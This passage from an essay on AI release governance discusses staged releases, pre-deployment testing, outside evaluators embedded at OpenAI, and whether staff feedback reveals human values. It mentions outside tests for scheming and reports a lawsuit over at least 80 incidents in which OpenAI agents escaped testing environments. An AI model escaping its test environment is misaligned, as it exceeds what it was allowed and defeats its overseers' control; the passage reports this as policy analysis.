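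This may work for practices that recruits know and care about, such as publishing risk reports, but it is less likely to work for a slow, expensive study of whether a model knows what payroll clerks want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland doubts that good practice in one country can be enough. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

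GPT-2's release is a small-scale example of the problem. Once Gokaslan and Cohen had published their version, OpenAI could no longer prevent other people from getting the full model's abilities. It could still study its own model, but the remaining stage of its release did much less to protect the public.

A review before public release also does nothing about harm that occurs earlier. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) includes an answer from an AI company stating that outside safety tests finished only after broad internal deployment. According to another answer, outside tests of situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence came before such deployment, but not all the other outside tests did. OpenAI's July and September incidents both involved unreleased research models. EconoTimes reports that California sued the company in November over at least 80 incidents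 in which its agents escaped from testing environments. The people who run the affected systems did not choose to take part in a trial.

Staff are also an unrepresentative group for learning about human values. Engineers at an AI company may be happy for an agent to rewrite their code without asking, and they know how to restore the old version. Their satisfaction with a model is little evidence of what a nurse or a shop owner would accept. Under the coverage rule, successful use by staff could justify letting the model do more in programming, but each new area would need evidence from the people who work in it.

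The company that wants to release a model usually also judges whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company has begun to let four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside it to provide an outside check. Amodei proposes a law that would require such evaluators at every frontier company and let the government block a release or an internal deployment. Lifland supports both ideas but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

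OpenAI's assessors are to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. With the same access, they could also ask staff which of the model's results the staff would have rejected. The answers would give the next release review some evidence about the model's knowledge of human values.
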